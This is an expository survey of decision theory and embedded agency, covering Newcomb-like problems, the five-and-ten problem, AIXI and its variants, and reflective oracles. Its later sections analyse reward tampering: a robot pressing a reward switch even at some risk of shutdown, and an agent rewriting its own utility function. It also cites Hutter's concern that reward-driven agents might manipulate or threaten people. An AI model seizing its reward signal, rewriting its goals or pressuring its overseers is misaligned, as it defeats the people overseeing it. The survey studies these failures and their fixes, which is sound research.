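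A common type of learner, the ε-greedy learner, takes the action with the highest estimate except in a small share of random trials. It can't settle on choosing between the cities with a fair coin because it always strongly favours one of them. Death goes to that city, and once the other city has the higher estimate, the learner switches. If its random trials become rarer over time, its average reward at each step approaches zero whichever city it favours.

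"Softmax" learners can do better because they give actions with similar estimates similar probabilities. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 points instead of 0. The best policy in this version is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and the learners reliably reached it if their randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability, and any learner that comes close to this policy tends to move away again. They prove that the learner's policy almost surely never settles under conditions that some softmax learners meet.

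They suspect the same is true of a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the learner's own probabilities, with 1 point for a win and −10 for a loss. They haven't proved this, but in their experiments the learners kept shifting between the three moves.

Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could estimate the value of each policy instead of each action, though it isn't clear how practical this would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Its agent, built for simple Newcomb-like problems, judges each policy by the lowest expected reward it would get across a range of possible environments.

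### Copies of the agent

An action can be evidence about the rest of the world even when nothing has predicted it. Suppose two machines run the same program and each has to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. On the causal reading, defecting earns a machine 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other machine does. On the evidential reading, each machine's choice shows what the other will do, so cooperating is worth 2 points and defecting 1.

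MacDermott and colleagues point out that "changing the program's choice" could mean two things here. An engineer could tamper with one machine, which would leave the other unchanged, or the source code could have a different result, in which case both machines would act differently. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, uses the second kind of change. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a defence of the theory, argues that you control what your twin does because you control your own algorithm and your twin runs the same one.

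*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys problems for agents that are part of their environments. Demski and Garrabrant observe that whether an agent controls one copy of itself or both depends on how we draw the boundary around it. They also ask how much control an agent has over a program that only resembles it. Its control should presumably fall as the resemblance weakens, but nobody has a formula for this. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it is also unclear how an agent could learn the probabilities that functional decision theory requires, because an experimenter can tamper with a machine but can't make the same source code give a different result everywhere.

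An agent that chooses a ratifiable policy may still coordinate poorly with its copy. Suppose both copies get 2 points if they choose A, 1 point if they choose B and nothing if their choices differ. Bell and colleagues find three ratifiable policies, which are always A, always B, and A with probability 1/3, worth 2, 1 and 2/3 points respectively. A learner that has settled on "always B" sees no benefit in trying A while its copy still chooses B, even though both would gain if their shared policy changed to "always A".

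### Choosing a policy before seeing the evidence

Under another proposal, the agent chooses a whole policy in advance and keeps to it whatever it observes. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full.

An agent that sees the million gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, on either the causal or the evidential reading. But the predictor will usually foresee this and leave the second box empty, so agents that take both boxes get $11,000 on average. An agent that would take one box on seeing the million, and both on finding the second box empty, gets an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Any agent that could bind itself in advance would choose this policy. The proposal is that an agent should act as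 though it had bound itself, even if it never had the chance.

This change is separate from the question of copies, as the verdicts that MacDermott and colleagues derive for six decision theories show.

| How the agent evaluates its options | Opaque box | Both boxes transparent | Playing against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Actions, causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
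| Actions, functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Policies, evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Policies, causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Policies, functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

A causal agent that chooses a policy takes one box, because the predictor responds to its policy. It still defects against a copy of itself, because changing one machine's policy has no physical effect on the other.

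Choosing in advance can also help an agent keep a secret. In a game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability, p, that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that any hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar half the time, for an average of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents.

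The objection is that Alice, with a low card, gives up 25 cents for the sake of a high card she didn't draw. If she plays only once, she can't get the money back. Her policy violates decision-tree separability, the principle in Gustafsson's money-pump argument that only outcomes the agent can still reach should affect its choice. Demski and Garrabrant add that choosing in advance makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, which an agent much smaller than its world can't do.

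### The five-and-ten problem

Every calculation so far has assigned a nonzero probability to each action. Everitt and colleagues explicitly require this, because an agent can't condition on an action to which its model gives probability zero. But an agent that understands its own program may know what it will do, and Demski and Garrabrant use a simple choice to show what can then go wrong.

An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and cares only about money. Suppose it knows that it will take the $5. To find the evidential value of taking the $10, it needs the probability of each outcome given that action:

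P(outcome | takes $10) = P(outcome and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0

The formula gives no answer, so the agent can't discover that it is making a mistake.

An agent that reasons by proof has a worse problem, because it can reach a definite but wrong answer. Let A be the amount the agent takes and U the amount it receives. The agent knows its own program and the program that describes its world, in which U always equals A. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one before its time runs out, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

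With enough time to search, the agent takes the $5, although it seems certain to take the $10. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem states that if a system can prove □P → P, where □P means "P is provable", then it can prove P.

The theorem relies on three properties of provability, which *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter on mathematical logic, sets out:

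1. If the system proves X, it also proves □X.
2. The system proves that if □(X → Y) and □X, then □Y.
3. The system proves that if □X, then □□X.

Now suppose the system proves □P → P. Logicians can construct a sentence L provably equivalent to "□L → P". If L is provable, then so is "□L → P", and by the third property so is □L. By the second property, P is then provable, and □P → P gives P. The system has therefore proved □L → P, which is equivalent to L. By the first property it also proves □L, and P follows.

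For the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The argument, which the agent can carry out itself, has these steps:

1. Suppose P is provable and the agent has time to find the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, finding this proof makes the agent take the $5. So A = 5.
3. U always equals A, so U = 5. This makes the first half of P true.
4. A is not 10. In logic, an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true.
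5. Both halves of P are true. The system has therefore shown that if P is provable, then P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Each step is valid, and P is true of this agent. The mistake is to treat "if A = 10 then U = 0" as information about what the $10 is worth, when it is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", which is a bad reason to take it.

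Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real agent has to stop searching at some point. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version for agents with limited resources. He uses the same kind of reasoning that costs one agent $5 to show that programs able to write proofs about each other can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

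### Repairs and their costs

One repair, which Demski and Garrabrant consider, is to have the agent search through proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first values it finds for both actions. This agent takes the $10, because the true values follow almost immediately from the world's program. But if somebody rewrites that program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the misleading proof may be shorter than the proof of the true values.

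Calculating the expected utility of an action that the agent is certain not to take can mean dividing by zero. One way to avoid this is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, for instance because a cosmic ray could damage its circuits, but the resulting values may still be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left path and would take the right one only if its circuits were damaged. If it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning in other ways too, so going right looks disastrous even if the right path is better.

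The "chicken rule" instead prevents the agent from proving which action it will take. Before comparing actions, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take one of them. If it finds one, it takes that action at once. A system that proves only true statements can't contain such a proof, since finding it would make its conclusion false. The agent therefore can't prove that it won't take the $10, so the argument using Löb's theorem no longer works. The drawback is that the agent can't prove what it will do even when its choice is obvious to everybody else.

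Proof-based agents that avoid the five-and-ten error can still make similar mistakes. In *Troll Bridge*, an agent gets 10 points for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put, but crossing yields −10 if its proof system is inconsistent. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. It would then cross only if it had also proved a better value for crossing, and proving two different values for an action it takes would make the system inconsistent. So crossing would yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, so it stays put even if its proof system is consistent.

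Agents that learn from experience can have a similar problem without proving anything. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that an agent may learn the value of its own policy correctly while remaining wrong about actions it never takes. If it underestimates the $10 and therefore always takes the $5, it never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds the same problem in agents that get their probabilities from a simulated betting market, where bets against an action lose no money if the agent never takes it.

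The usual remedy is ε-exploration, in which the agent takes every action with some small probability. An agent that takes the $5 at random once in a hundred rounds, and otherwise takes the $10, loses an average of 5 cents a round. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices.

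Even unpredictable exploration can mislead an agent about the value of an action. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft might go unpredicted or unpunished, so the agent could conclude from experience that stealing is profitable. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent whose normal policy was to steal. Exploration measures what happens when chance imposes an action, which is close to the causal reading, so it misses any response to the agent's usual behaviour.

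In the five-and-ten problem, a programmer could replace the agent's output with each amount in turn and run the world's program. It would return $5 and $10, so the agent would take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant accept that the problem is easy from the outside, but argue that anyone who solves it this way has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and that making this division is most of the difficulty. In this world the agent's output appears in only one place. If the world also contained a copy of the agent or a prediction of its choice, the programmer would have to decide whether to replace those too.

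## An agent that is part of the world it models

A programmer who replaces an agent's output and reruns the world's program is outside that world. Standard theories of learning put the agent in much the same position. The most complete of these is the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI interacts with an unknown environment but is not part of it.

### AIXI

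*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* starts with the ideal agent for a known environment and replaces the known probabilities with a weighted mixture of every environment that a computer program could simulate. AIXI's action at step k is

aₖ = argmax over aₖ of Σ over eₖ of … max over aₘ of Σ over eₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

where

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q that outputs e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ

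The terms have these meanings:

- a₁…aₘ are the agent's actions from its first step to its last, step m.
- eₜ is the percept at step t, which consists of an observation and a reward, rₜ.
- q is a candidate environment, a program that reads each action and outputs the next percept.
- ℓ(q) is the length of that program in bits. Each extra bit halves the program's weight, so simpler environments count for more.
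- ξ is the combined weight of all the programs that reproduce the percepts so far and then produce a given future.
- The sums average over future percepts, and the maxima assume that the agent takes its best action at every later step.

Suppose that only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², a ratio of four to one, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Under the shorter program, action A earns 1 and action B earns 0. Under the longer one, A earns 0 and B earns 5. If this is the last step, the expected reward is 0.8 for A and 1 for B, so AIXI takes B. If more steps remain and B earns 0, the longer program no longer fits the history and drops out of the sum, so AIXI needs no separate rule for learning. AIXI will also try an action to gain information when the information is worth more than the reward it gives up.

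The theory makes four assumptions about the agent's place in the world:

1. The true environment is among the programs, which is the assumption of realisability.
2. Computation costs nothing. The agent considers infinitely many programs before each action and loses no time.
3. The environment can send the agent percepts but can't change how it chooses.
4. The objective is fixed. The agent maximises the total reward in its percepts, whatever produces that reward.

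Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of agent dualistic, and compare it to a video game player, who interacts with the game only through the screen and controller. Other writers call it Cartesian. A delivery robot, by contrast, is an embedded agent, because its program runs on a chip inside the world it drives through.

### When every hypothesis is false

AIXI doesn't need realisability to predict nearly as well as any computable prediction rule. Log loss, a standard way to score forecasters, is 1 bit when an event happens that the forecaster gave a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and so on. Over a sequence of any length, AIXI's total loss exceeds that of a program ℓ bits long by at most about ℓ bits. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this holds even if the world isn't computable.

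Matching the best available hypothesis is little help if all of them are wrong. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one-third of the time or two-thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds on the second hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the odds follow the running difference between heads and tails, which never settles. After 100 tosses, a difference of ten is common and gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. If somebody then charges 10 cents to bet a dollar at even odds, the agent expects to gain about 23 cents, but on average it loses the 10 cents.

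Demski and Garrabrant list other problems that can arise without realisability. The agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causal structure may be wrong. Existing guarantees for AIXI's actions all assume realisability. If the environment is drawn at random from AIXI's own prior, AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward, but this is almost the definition of AIXI. A variant that randomises its actions somewhat approaches optimal behaviour in the long run, in any environment that behaves like a computer program with access to random numbers.

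### A world larger than the agent

AIXI is uncomputable, so no computable world could contain it. An agent that does fit inside a world can't have a different memory configuration for every state of that world. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ configurations, and a world that contains this memory and anything else that can vary has more than 2ⁿ states.

A small agent could still hold a correct model of the world. It might store the laws of physics and the world's starting conditions, which could be short, but be unable to work out most of what follows from them. Demski and Garrabrant accept that this is possible, but the agent's problem is then one of computation instead of size. The standard theory assumes that a Bayesian agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, so uncertainty about those consequences, which they call logical uncertainty, doesn't fit the theory. If an agent can't calculate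 what a hypothesis predicts, it doesn't know how much weight to give that hypothesis when new evidence arrives.

Hutter's own response to the limits on computation is AIXItl, an agent that considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most time t per step. It searches for proofs that a program's estimates of its own future reward are sound, and follows the program with the highest proven estimate. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within these limits whose estimates can be proved sound in this way. But AIXItl itself needs time of order t × 2^l per step. Even if l is 100 bits, which is far too short for a useful program, that is about 10³⁰ times the limit t it sets for the programs.

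Bounded optimality, a proposal from 1995, instead compares programs that all run on the same machine. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, separate an agent's program from its agent function, the rule that gives its action after every possible sequence of percepts. A perfectly rational agent has the best function of all:

f_opt = argmax over f of V(f, E)

Here V is expected utility and E is a set of possible environments with a probability for each. A bounded-optimal agent has the best program that its machine, M, can run:

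l_opt = argmax over programs l for M of V(l, M, E)

The two can differ because thinking takes time. In tournament chess, a program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find the best move, but it would lose on time first. Russell and Subramanian estimate that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected tournament score. Any such program is bounded-optimal for that computer, even though nobody knows what it is.

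One case they can solve is a mail-sorting machine, which has to choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The machine has three rules for reading addresses. A rule's quality is the expected reward from acting on its answer.

| Rule | Running time | Quality | Expected reward if it runs alone |
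|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 2 | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

Rule 3 gives the best answers but often finishes too late. Running rule 2 alone earns 0.25, and so does running rule 1 first as a fallback and then rule 2. If the next letter always arrived after exactly ten seconds, rule 3 would be best. Russell and Subramanian prove that a machine with a known deadline should run the highest-quality rule that finishes in time.

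Bounded optimality applies the "argmax" in the definition of an agent to programs instead of actions. A bounded-optimal program may take a worse action in some situation than another program would have. But somebody outside the machine has to know the probabilities in E and search for the best program, and the theory doesn't count the computation this search requires. The environment also affects the program only through percepts. Bounded optimality therefore accounts for limits on the agent's computation but still assumes a boundary between the agent and its environment.

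### An automaton inside its environment

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, December 2025) puts the agent inside the environment from the start. The paper covers environments that can carry out any computation and in which each part changes according to its immediate surroundings. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, the grid of cells that contains gliders. A cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours, and its state two steps ahead depends on the block of 25 cells centred on it.

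In such an environment, an agent is a machine made of a finite set of cells. It has inputs, outputs and an internal state, and the ordinary rules of the grid carry out all its calculations. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the inputs are the only outside cells that affect the internal ones, the machine is equivalent to an agent with memory acting in a POMDP with infinitely many states. The usual boundary between agent and environment therefore reappears, defined by which cells influence which.

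The number of internal cells limits which patterns of behaviour the machine can produce. For example, a machine with three bits of internal state has eight configurations. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier configuration within eight steps and then repeat itself, so it can't output a 1 on every ninth step and a 0 on all the others. Adding cells raises the limit but doesn't remove it, because the grid is always larger than the machine.

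Lewandowski and colleagues also propose an objective for such agents, called interactivity. Interactivity is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that produces the same behaviour when given the agent's past behaviour. An agent scores highly if its future is complex but predictable from its past. In their learning version of this objective, an agent that stops learning is always suboptimal. This result doesn't hold for every objective. A delivery robot whose objective is to deliver parcels, and which has found the best policy for a battery that never changes, does no worse if it stops learning.

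One test of learning algorithms had networks pursue interactivity while each observed only its own actions. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, and larger ones reached higher levels, but interactivity collapsed in networks with a common kind of nonlinear unit. The test measures how well an algorithm keeps adapting, but it included no outside world, so it did not test an agent that is smaller than its world.

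### The falling anvil

Under AIXI's third assumption, the environment can't damage the agent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* models the agent and environment as two machines that exchange symbols on shared tapes, and each also has a work tape that the other can't reach. *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes two events that break this arrangement: an agent drops an anvil on its own head, or eats a mushroom that changes how it thinks. Neither could harm a truly Cartesian agent, since its environment can only send it information.

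The assumption can lead to bad choices. Suppose the delivery robot is at High and can take a shortcut that is open for one step. The shortcut delivers three parcels instead of two and uses the battery in the same way. It also passes a strong magnet, which damages the robot's program so that it always works from then on and never charges. If the robot assumes that it will go on choosing the best action, it values the shortcut at

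3 + 0.45 × 13.79 + 0.45 × 12.41 = 14.79

This is more than the 13.79 it expects from its usual route, so it takes the shortcut. But a robot that always works gets only 6.61 from High and 3.64 from Low, so the shortcut is really worth

3 + 0.45 × 6.61 + 0.45 × 3.64 = 7.61

A modeller can correct the mistake and keep the boundary by adding "damaged" states in which every command has the same effect as "work". AIXI doesn't need the modeller to add these, because its hypotheses already include programs that ignore all the agent's actions after an anvil falls. A dualistic agent can therefore represent the effects of its own destruction, but it lacks evidence of them. Every step in its history comes from a time when it was working properly, so a program in which its actions stop mattering after an anvil falls fits that history no better than one in which they always matter. The program without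 the exception will often be shorter, and so will have more weight.

Hutter raises the same problem for robots with batteries. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, before it can learn from the experience. He concludes that an autonomous robot needs some built-in ability to survive, as animals have reflexes and, in many species, a protected childhood. In his more general example, there are two possible environments, and the agent's first action decides whether it gets a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. The action that gives a reward of 1 in one environment gives 0 in the other, so no agent can do well in both, however much it can compute.

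A more radical response is to remove the agent's private tape. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) first let the agent and environment share storage, so the environment can rewrite the agent's memory. They then have the environment carry out all of the agent's computations. They present the result as a measure of intelligence that combines a universal measure with bounded optimality, for an agent whose environment can modify it and limits its time and space.

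In this model an anvil falling on the agent is an ordinary event, but little remains of the usual idea of an agent. Wyeth and Hutter describe the agent as a collection of bits on the environment's tape, and doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can explain much about intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring define intelligence by reference to a kind of superintelligent designer, who looks at the world from outside and chooses which agent to put into it. This moves the outside point of view from the agent to the designer, who makes the only free choice in the model.

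### The reward switch

AIXI's reward arrives in its percepts, and an embedded agent may be able to reach whatever produces it, as the delivery robot could when it shook its scanner. Suppose the robot is at High and can press a switch instead. Pressing it earns nothing at that step. From the next step on, the switch sends the robot a reward of 10 at every step, while the robot stays beside it and delivers nothing. With γ = 0.9, the future signal is worth

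0.9 × 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 90

Working and charging as usual is worth 13.79, less than pressing the switch, so a robot that maximises its future signal presses it. If the robot instead judges its options by parcels delivered, pressing the switch is worth 0, even though its predictions are the same. The reward need not be large for the signal-maximising robot to press the switch, since anything above about 1.53 per step is worth more than making deliveries.

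Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that some kinds of advanced agent would take control of their own inputs in this way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) compares this to experiments in which rats could stimulate the reward circuits of their own brains.

Hutter thought AIXI would probably not tamper with its own rewards. He argued that if rewards depend on survival, tampering would be unlikely to help the agent survive, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. His argument depends on how likely the tampering is to shorten the agent's life. Suppose the owner may notice the idle robot and shut it down after any step at which the switch gives a reward. The robot will still press the switch unless the chance of a shutdown is above about 61% each time. Hutter also expected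 that agents rewarded by people might manipulate or threaten those people, and he saw this as a problem with any intelligence greater than ours.

To protect the reward signal, designers could put its source in a box inside the agent, an idea Demski and Garrabrant consider. The box could penalise any attempt to tamper with it, but an agent clever enough to disable the box would still have reason to, because its goal is a high output from the box. Demski and Garrabrant prefer to change how the agent evaluates plans, an approach they credit to Daniel Dewey. The agent predicts the outcome of each plan and evaluates that outcome with its present utility function. The delivery robot would then predict that pressing the switch leads to no deliveries and give the plan a value of 0.

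This solves the problem of the switch if someone can write down the right utility function. If the agent has to learn the function from people, it may have a reason to interfere with them instead. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a drug that makes people want nothing but the drug. An agent meant to satisfy people's preferences could make its task easier by giving them the drug.

### Rewriting the agent

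An embedded agent may also be able to change its own program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) covers changes to what the agent does and to what it wants. Suppose, with the same numbers as in the switch example, that the delivery robot can spend a step replacing its utility function with one that gives 10 points for every later step, whatever happens. If the robot values each future step by the function it will have then, the replacement is worth 90. If it uses its present function and foresees that it would have no reason to deliver parcels after the change, the replacement is worth 0.

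To refuse the replacement, the robot must judge the future by its present utility function and also foresee how the replacement will change its behaviour. Suppose it values only parcels but assumes that its later self will go on working and charging as before. It then calculates that the replacement only delays its work by one step, which reduces the value of its future from 13.79 to 0.9 × 13.79, or 12.41. It would accept the replacement for a one-off bonus of two parcels, and would then never deliver another.

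Even an agent that wants to preserve its goals has to decide whether to trust its later self, which may know more and reason better. Demski and Garrabrant note that, for an embedded agent, this is much the same problem as building a separate successor. The agent can't predict each of its successor's actions, because if it could, it wouldn't need a better reasoner. It therefore has to trust the successor in general terms, and it can trust too much or too little.

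Suppose the agent trusts its successor because both use the same proof system, and the agent believes that whatever this system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about itself can prove anything, including falsehoods. An agent that trusts later versions of itself without any such proof can make the opposite mistake and put off a task forever. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares describe this problem in a reply to Orseau and Ring, which MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announces. Suppose the agent has to press a button once, at any time it likes. It reasons that its later self will press the button, so it needn't do so now. Each later self reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses it. Demski and Garrabrant report that the solutions so far apply only to restricted kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable result instead of the best one.

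### Joint AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses predict percepts and take the agent's actions as given. An obvious way to embed AIXI is to have its hypotheses predict the actions too. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse this variant, which they call Joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers had generally assumed it would fail, but apparently nobody had examined it in detail.

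Joint AIXI applies one universal distribution to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. It predicts the next percept by conditioning on the history and the action it is considering, so it treats that action as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable, and one gives the agent's next action a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. When Joint AIXI considers that action, it assigns the two hypotheses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before it sees the resulting percept. AIXI would leave them equal, because its hypotheses don't assign probabilities to its actions. Joint AIXI is therefore close to the evidential reading of P(s'|s,a).

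Wyeth and Hutter test both agents on an environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. A person would understand this after a few steps. But for some sequence of actions, the probability Joint AIXI gives to the next reward matching the action does not converge to 1, and the total probability it gives to the correct rewards shrinks to zero. For AIXI, that total probability stays above a fixed positive level whatever the actions are.

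The proof uses a sequence of actions that an adversary chooses to mislead the predictor and that no computer program could generate. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because Joint AIXI's actions come from a process that is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so it is difficult to guarantee anything about them. Joint AIXI's own policy may never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the agent would learn to behave well in practice.

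A small change, normalising the universal distribution, removes the failure. The distribution allows for programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Normalising divides each of them by their total. For instance, probabilities of 0.6 for the correct reward and 0.1 for the wrong one become about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter show that after this change, Joint AIXI's probability for the correct percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment, even if an adversary chooses all the actions. Normalising would not have removed probability from the wrong reward, so in the copying environment the missing probability must have gone to the possibility that the sequence would stop. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

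### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI lacks realisability because none of its hypotheses can compute what it will do. The same difficulty arises whenever two agents try to predict each other. If each runs the other's program, neither program finishes. Prediction can also lead to contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of builders who will look at a map of an unfinished road and then build the road somewhere else, so no map of it can be right.

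In 2015, Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, which avoids both problems. An oracle is an imaginary source of answers to questions that ordinary programs can't settle, such as whether another program will ever finish. An oracle usually can't answer questions about programs that consult it, but a reflective oracle can, because it answers at random wherever a definite answer would lead to a contradiction.

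Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer is wrong, because the program always outputs 0 if the oracle always returns yes, and always outputs 1 if it always returns no. But if the oracle returns each answer with probability 1/2, the two outputs are equally likely and neither answer is a mistake. Similarly, rock-paper-scissors is in equilibrium when each player chooses each move with probability 1/3.

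Reflective AIXI's hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle. The agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain it and other agents like it. The theory can therefore satisfy realisability. An ordinary computer can approximate at least one reflective oracle with ever better answers, though it can't determine when an answer is final. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better starting point for practical approximations than anything known for AIXI. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to its own reasoning.

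### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI, from 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts how it will behave later and picks the action that is best now if the prediction is right. Suppose the delivery robot expects to work at every later step. In Low it will still charge now, because charging once and then working is better than always working. As its record of charging grows, it should come to expect to charge in Low, and the values it calculates move towards those of the optimal policy.

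Self-AIXI needs a version of realisability, because its guarantee requires an optimal policy to be among those it considers. Wyeth and Hutter note that reflective oracles make this easy to arrange. Self-AIXI's prior also makes its policy and environment independent, so under that prior its actions carry no information about the environment.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) drops this assumption of independence. Each agent has beliefs about the whole universe, including itself, its environment and any other agents, and it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions converge on the truth, even when the environment keeps changing because other agents are learning.

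These agents expect to meet others like themselves because the universal prior gives more weight to shorter descriptions. Suppose an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, and a universe needs only ten extra bits to state that a second agent runs the same program. The prior probability that the programs match is then roughly 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ if the two programs were independent. If a different program would match the agent's moves only half the time, the second agent is about as likely as not to be a copy after ten matching moves in a row. After twenty, it is nearly certain to be one.

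This affects what the agents do, because they evaluate their actions evidentially. Meulemans and colleagues define a new equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. They prove that agents approach this equilibrium if their hypotheses include the truth. The equilibrium can involve cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where standard game theory predicts that both sides will defect. Anyone who prefers the causal reading will regard this cooperation as a mistake, and the proof doesn't settle that dispute.

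Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a set of hypotheses that includes every computable universe and satisfies realisability. Their idealised agent, like reflective AIXI, therefore still has unlimited computing power. It can have beliefs about universes in which its own behaviour changes, which AIXI can't do directly, but the theory still defines each of its actions as the result of its own planning. Its objective is still the reward in its percepts. If the delivery robot predicted its own actions perfectly, it would foresee spending the rest of its life beside the switch and would still value that future at 90.

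## Whether any system counts as a utility maximiser

Someone who watched the robot sit beside its switch without knowing how it worked could conclude that it wanted the signal, that it wanted to sit still, or that it had broken down, since all three explanations fit its behaviour. If an observer may choose any utility function and any transition model to explain a system's behaviour, it is hard to see what behaviour would not count as maximising expected utility.

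### The triviality objection

In the simplest case, the reward is zero for every action in every state. Every policy then has the same return, so every policy is optimal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* traces this observation to Stuart Russell in 1998 and to Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. They were working on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

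An observer can rule out the zero reward by requiring the behaviour to be the only optimal one. But consider the thermostat whose installer connected the heater backwards. If it earns 1 point each time it switches the heater on in a cold room and 0 for leaving it off, switching on is the only optimal action, even though the room gets colder. The same trick works for any deterministic system:

1. A system is an agent if its behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function and some transition model.
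2. A deterministic system follows a rule that gives its next output after any history of inputs.
3. Let the system earn 1 point for each step at which its output follows that rule, and 0 for any other step.
4. Following the rule then maximises expected utility under every transition model, and any departure from it lowers the total.
5. Every deterministic system is therefore an agent.

A rock counts as a utility maximiser that follows the rule "stay where you are". The argument is valid, so anyone who wants a useful descriptive definition has to change its first step. They can restrict which utilities and models count, or require a description to do more than fit the system's behaviour.

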